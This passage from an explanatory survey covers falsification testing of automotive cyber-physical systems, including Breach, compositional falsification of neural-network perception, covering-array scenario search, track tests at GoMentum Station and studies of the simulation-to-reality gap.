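Toyota later combined requirement mining with model checking, which examines all possible behaviours of software within set limits. In an earlier trial on a single software module, model checking had taken 560 minutes of work, half of it spent working out whether the module's counterexamples could occur in the whole system. Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues from Toyota and Berkeley used Breach to reduce this work in *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification* (2016).

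The test used a simulated engine running a production controller with 300,000 lines of C code and a rare fault inserted deliberately. The requirement was that an actuator's output stay below 150. Breach first mined the range of each input that the module receives when the whole system runs. Without these ranges, the model checker had produced a counterexample with an atmospheric pressure of 3.5 bar, which could not occur on the road, but with them it produced one at 1.0 bar.

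Breach then searched for driving inputs that would bring the whole system into the state described by that counterexample. The researchers expressed this as a requirement that the system always stay at least a certain distance from the state, so that falsifying it would bring the system close to that state. The search found a system-level violation. The combined method was more than 20 minutes faster than falsification alone.

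That is a single comparison on a fault that the researchers had planted. The combined method can also miss real faults, because if a mined range is too narrow, the model checker never considers the values outside it. The final simulation can't recover those faults, since it only checks counterexamples that the model checker has produced. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (2019) compared the two approaches on a set of industrial Simulink models and found that they complemented each other, which also supports combining them.

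Donzé went on to work at Decyphir, a French company that builds testing tools for cyber-physical systems. *BreachFlows* (Donzé, 2020) describes an extension and front end for Breach that the company was developing to add the features that industrial users need. Breach itself was open source, and Donzé reported that it was used in academia and in industry, particularly by carmakers. Decyphir advertises connections to standard design software and readable formats for writing temporal-logic requirements.

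Breach is now a general toolbox for checking and testing signals. According to Verimag, it can check recorded data against STL requirements, run large batches of Simulink tests and falsify requirements with several optimizers. It also works with other simulators, and researchers have used it to test driving systems that contain image classifiers. Verimag's *Breach* page also lists STLRom, a separate C++ library with a Python interface. STLRom monitors a run in progress by computing upper and lower bounds on its final robustness.

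## Testing vehicles that perceive with neural networks

The transmission and engine tests described so far had a few signals as inputs, such as throttle and brake. A self-driving car also takes in camera images. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe its software as a chain in which a perception component, often a neural network, turns sensor data into objects and distances, a planner uses these to choose a path, and a low-level controller works the steering, throttle and brakes. The rest of the car may compensate when the network misreads an image, so falsification has to find the mistakes that cause crashes.

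### What a camera changes

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, each from 0 to 255, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits. Control points don't help, because interpolating between a few pixel values doesn't produce a road scene.

Requirements for perception are also hard to formalize. Engineers can easily write "the speed stays below 120" in temporal logic, but they have no formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of correctness for perception components, so it states the requirement for the whole car instead. An automatic emergency brake, for example, must always keep the distance to the obstacle ahead above zero. A misread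 image then matters only if it leads to a collision. The method still has to recognize misread images, but this is easy because the researchers generate each picture and know what is in it.

### Narrowing the search to images that matter

Dreossi and colleagues tested a Simulink model of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the brake relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies images by whether they contain a car. The car starts up to 60 metres away, at up to 40 mph.

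Breach maps the safe combinations of starting speed and distance twice, once with a perfect classifier in place of the network and once with a classifier that is always wrong. Neither map requires images, so the search has only two dimensions. The region worth searching is U⁺ \ U⁻, the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier (U⁺) but not with the wrong one (U⁻). Starts that lead to a crash even with perfect perception are already counterexamples, and they point to a fault elsewhere in the design.

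The method assumes that the worst case is a classifier that is always wrong. A classifier that alternates between right and wrong answers could conceivably cause a crash from a starting state that is safe with either an always-right or an always-wrong classifier, and the search would miss it.

A separate analyzer then looks for misclassified images in the region, running only the network. It generates pictures of a car on a desert highway and varies the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, which reduces the image space to a three-dimensional cube. The analyzer samples the cube with sequences that cover it more evenly than random points do, and fits a simple function to the network's outputs to show where the errors cluster. The researchers defined by hand how each picture's distance setting corresponds to a starting distance in the brake model, so Breach can run the full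 simulation with a misclassified picture and check whether the car crashes. If it doesn't, the method updates the region and continues.

Dreossi and colleagues gave 1,000 generated pictures to each of two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. Inception-v3 recognized the car more often. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognize those in either lane, which suggests that its training data included too few pictures of cars in the middle. The fitted function's output differed from AlexNet's on about 9% of 300 new pictures and from Inception-v3's on about 17%. These percentages measure how well the function fits, not how often the networks missed a car.

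The table gives results from full simulations with AlexNet and dim pictures. Robustness here is the car's shortest distance to the obstacle during the run, in metres. It can be far below zero because the simulated car apparently continues through the obstacle.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Obstacle's position | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
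| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right lane | +9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Left lane | +12.41 |

In two of these cases, the researchers moved the obstacle into a lane, where AlexNet recognized it, and the car stopped in time from the same speed and distance, so AlexNet's errors had caused those crashes. Other errors were harmless. For example, when the car was travelling at 28 mph and was 50 metres from the obstacle, it stopped with 9.93 metres to spare.

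Inception-v3 made an isolated error on a picture of a car 4.88 metres away, well within radar range. At that distance the brake doesn't use the classifier, and the car crashes from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph whether or not the network detects the obstacle. A test of the network alone would have flagged this error even though it doesn't affect whether the car crashes.

In 2018, an extended version of the paper added a test in a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company. The researchers trained a small network on 1,000 images to detect cows on the road, and it classified 95% of the validation images correctly. They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to four metres, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. This revealed a cluster of errors and one isolated error. Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision,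 but they don't give a count.

The Udacity test skipped the step with perfect and always-wrong classifiers, so only the Simulink test supports the full method. Dreossi and colleagues did not compare either test with random sampling. Their results show that the method can find crashes caused by perception errors, but not how many simulations it saves.

The paper's acknowledgement lists four NSF awards: CNS-1646208, CNS-1545126, CCF-1837132 and CCF-1139138. It doesn't show whether any of them came from the CPS program. The other funders were two DARPA programs, Toyota, the Berkeley Deep Drive research program and TerraSwarm, a semiconductor-industry research centre that DARPA co-sponsored. Nvidia donated a graphics processor.

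### Covering arrays and guided search

Fainekos's group in Arizona, working with Toyota, searched whole driving scenarios directly, without first analysing the network on separate images (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*). Each test is therefore a full simulation, which takes longer than classifying one image, but the search can use the car's behaviour from the start.

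In the test scenario, a car drives down a one-way street between parked vehicles, towards another vehicle stopped at a crosswalk. A pedestrian steps out between two parked cars, crosses most of the road and turns back. The neural network SqueezeDet detects objects in the camera images, and a simple controller brakes or steers to avoid them.

The scenario has 16 settings. Thirteen are discrete: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. The other three are continuous: the starting position of the test car, the position of one parked vehicle and the pedestrian's walking speed. A search can change the walking speed slightly and check whether robustness falls, but it can't make small changes to a discrete setting such as a car's colour.

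Tuncali and colleagues tested the discrete settings with a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every pair of values from any two settings. They divided each continuous setting into four levels so that the array could include it too. Trying every combination of the 16 settings would take 31.25 billion tests, but 47 were enough to cover all 2,562 pairs. If the network fails to see a particular parked car when the car is white and there is fog, at least one of the 47 tests will include that pair. The array may miss a failure that requires three particular values at once. Studies of ordinary software have found that combinations of two to four inputs expose more than 90% of failures, but that figure may not hold for neural networks.

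The method then keeps the discrete values from the most promising test, and S-TaLiRo varies the three continuous settings using simulated annealing, which is related to its original random walk. In one array test, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. With the same colours and models, simulated annealing found positions and a walking speed for which the missed detection led to a rear-end collision.

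Crashes were easy to find with such a simple controller, so the researchers searched for near misses and very gentle collisions. These cases are more useful to a designer than a crash that no controller could have avoided. The search therefore minimized the absolute value of robustness, which is close to zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior.

Tuncali and colleagues compared three strategies over 20 trials each, with 200 simulations per trial. The covering array followed by simulated annealing came closest to the boundary on average. The array followed by random values for the continuous settings came second, and random values for all 16 settings came last. They give the averages only in a graph. They also did not count crashes, so their comparison doesn't show whether the guided method finds more crashes than random testing.

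In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues added radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They also wrote requirements for perception. One requires the car to classify an object correctly within one second of the object becoming visible to the lidar. A program can check this in simulation because the simulator records each object's type and position. This partly solves the specification problem, but only where such a record exists. The group released its software, Sim-ATAV, as an add-on to S-TaLiRo.

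Both papers acknowledge NSF awards CNS-1446730 and 1350420 without naming a program. Award 1350420 is Fainekos's CAREER award, and Arizona State University lists the 2018 paper among that project's presentations.

### Whether simulated failures happen on a real road

All of these crashes took place in computer-generated scenes. A network might miss a simulated pedestrian but recognize a real one, or the reverse. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested for such differences with a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The team included Seshia and researchers from LG and a regional branch of the American Automobile Association.

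The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of part of the site. In the test scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and continues. The simulations varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian were required to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. VerifAI, a falsification toolkit from Berkeley, ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2% violated this requirement.

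The researchers chose seven of these cases and repeated them on the track with a Lincoln MKZ, the open-source driving software Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. Setting up took eight people half a day.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

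Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track in 62.5% of runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Cases that were safe in simulation were safe on the track in 93.3% of runs. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, but eight runs of two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often failures in simulation also occur on the track.

Distances in simulation and on the track matched less well than the verdicts did. In the case that was safe in simulation but failed on the track, the closest approach was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one of the three track runs. That case had a larger simulated margin than one of the two cases in the safest group. The results of nearby simulations were a better warning here than the case's own robustness.

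Fremont and colleagues also reran four of the track tests in simulation, using the pedestrian timings they had recorded. They compared the car's simulated and real paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst mismatch between two runs in position or timing. The average distances were between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. With a small enough distance, a temporal-logic guarantee could carry over from the simulator to the real car, but the researchers concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough for this.

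A perception failure caused only one of the six unsafe track runs, the one in which the car hit the dummy. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The researchers attributed four of the other runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

Three of the NSF awards that supported the compositional method also supported the track tests. Fremont and colleagues identify CNS-1545126 as the VeHICaL project but don't name its NSF program. They give award 1837132 the prefix CNS, while Dreossi and colleagues give it CCF, so the prefixes in acknowledgements are not always reliable.

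Newer experiments show that simulation can overstate or understate how often a driving system fails. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares a small robotic car's runs on indoor tracks with the same runs in simulation and in mixed reality, which adds simulated objects to real sensor data while the real car drives. It tests two driving systems, a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a system that detects obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving the track.

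| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course, every system succeeded in all three settings. To find out why the lidar system failed, the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so perception had caused the failures. A small indoor car may not behave like a full-size one, but the results show that a system can pass every simulated test and still have serious perception faults.

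*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports tests of a full-size vehicle on a closed road, with 15 runs of each of two scenarios that a generator had designed to be dangerous. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction in 73.3% of runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60%. These tests confirm that some simulated dangers are real, but they don't show how many real dangers simulation misses, because the researchers repeated only scenarios that were dangerous in simulation.

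Checking simulated failures against existing recordings is cheaper than staging the failures. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches real driving data for moments that match a failure scenario, so engineers can run the perception system on the real images. But a recording is fixed, so it can't show how the road would have looked if the car had braked or steered differently.

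There is still little direct evidence on how often simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that only eight reported pass/fail results or how often the automated driving system disengaged. They call for sets of matched simulated and physical tests that report both missed failures and false alarms. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports practitioners' view that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for perception.

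### Recent awards

NSF has continued to fund both falsification and the search for proofs. An award to Khouloud Gaaloul, from March 2024 to February 2026, funded work on falsifying systems that contain AI. CPS-VO's *Model-Based Verification for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a plan to collect benchmark models, measure how well existing falsification tools handle them, and then build a new open-source tool. To find severe failures with fewer simulations, the tool would use optimization to find the riskiest parts of the input space and reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to search those parts for the worst violations.

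The award's title begins "CRII: CPS". CRII is an NSF grant scheme for early-career computing researchers, so the title shows that the subject is CPS but doesn't prove that the CPS program funded the award. CPS-VO lists neither the amount nor the funding program.

*Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems* has a clearer link to the CPS program, because NSF's record lists CPS among the award's programs. The $600,000 award went to Sankaranarayanan at the University of Colorado Boulder and runs from June 2026 to May 2029. The project aims to make reachability proofs work for complex nonlinear systems, including those with AI components. Such a proof would apply to a real car only if the model used in the proof matched the car closely enough.
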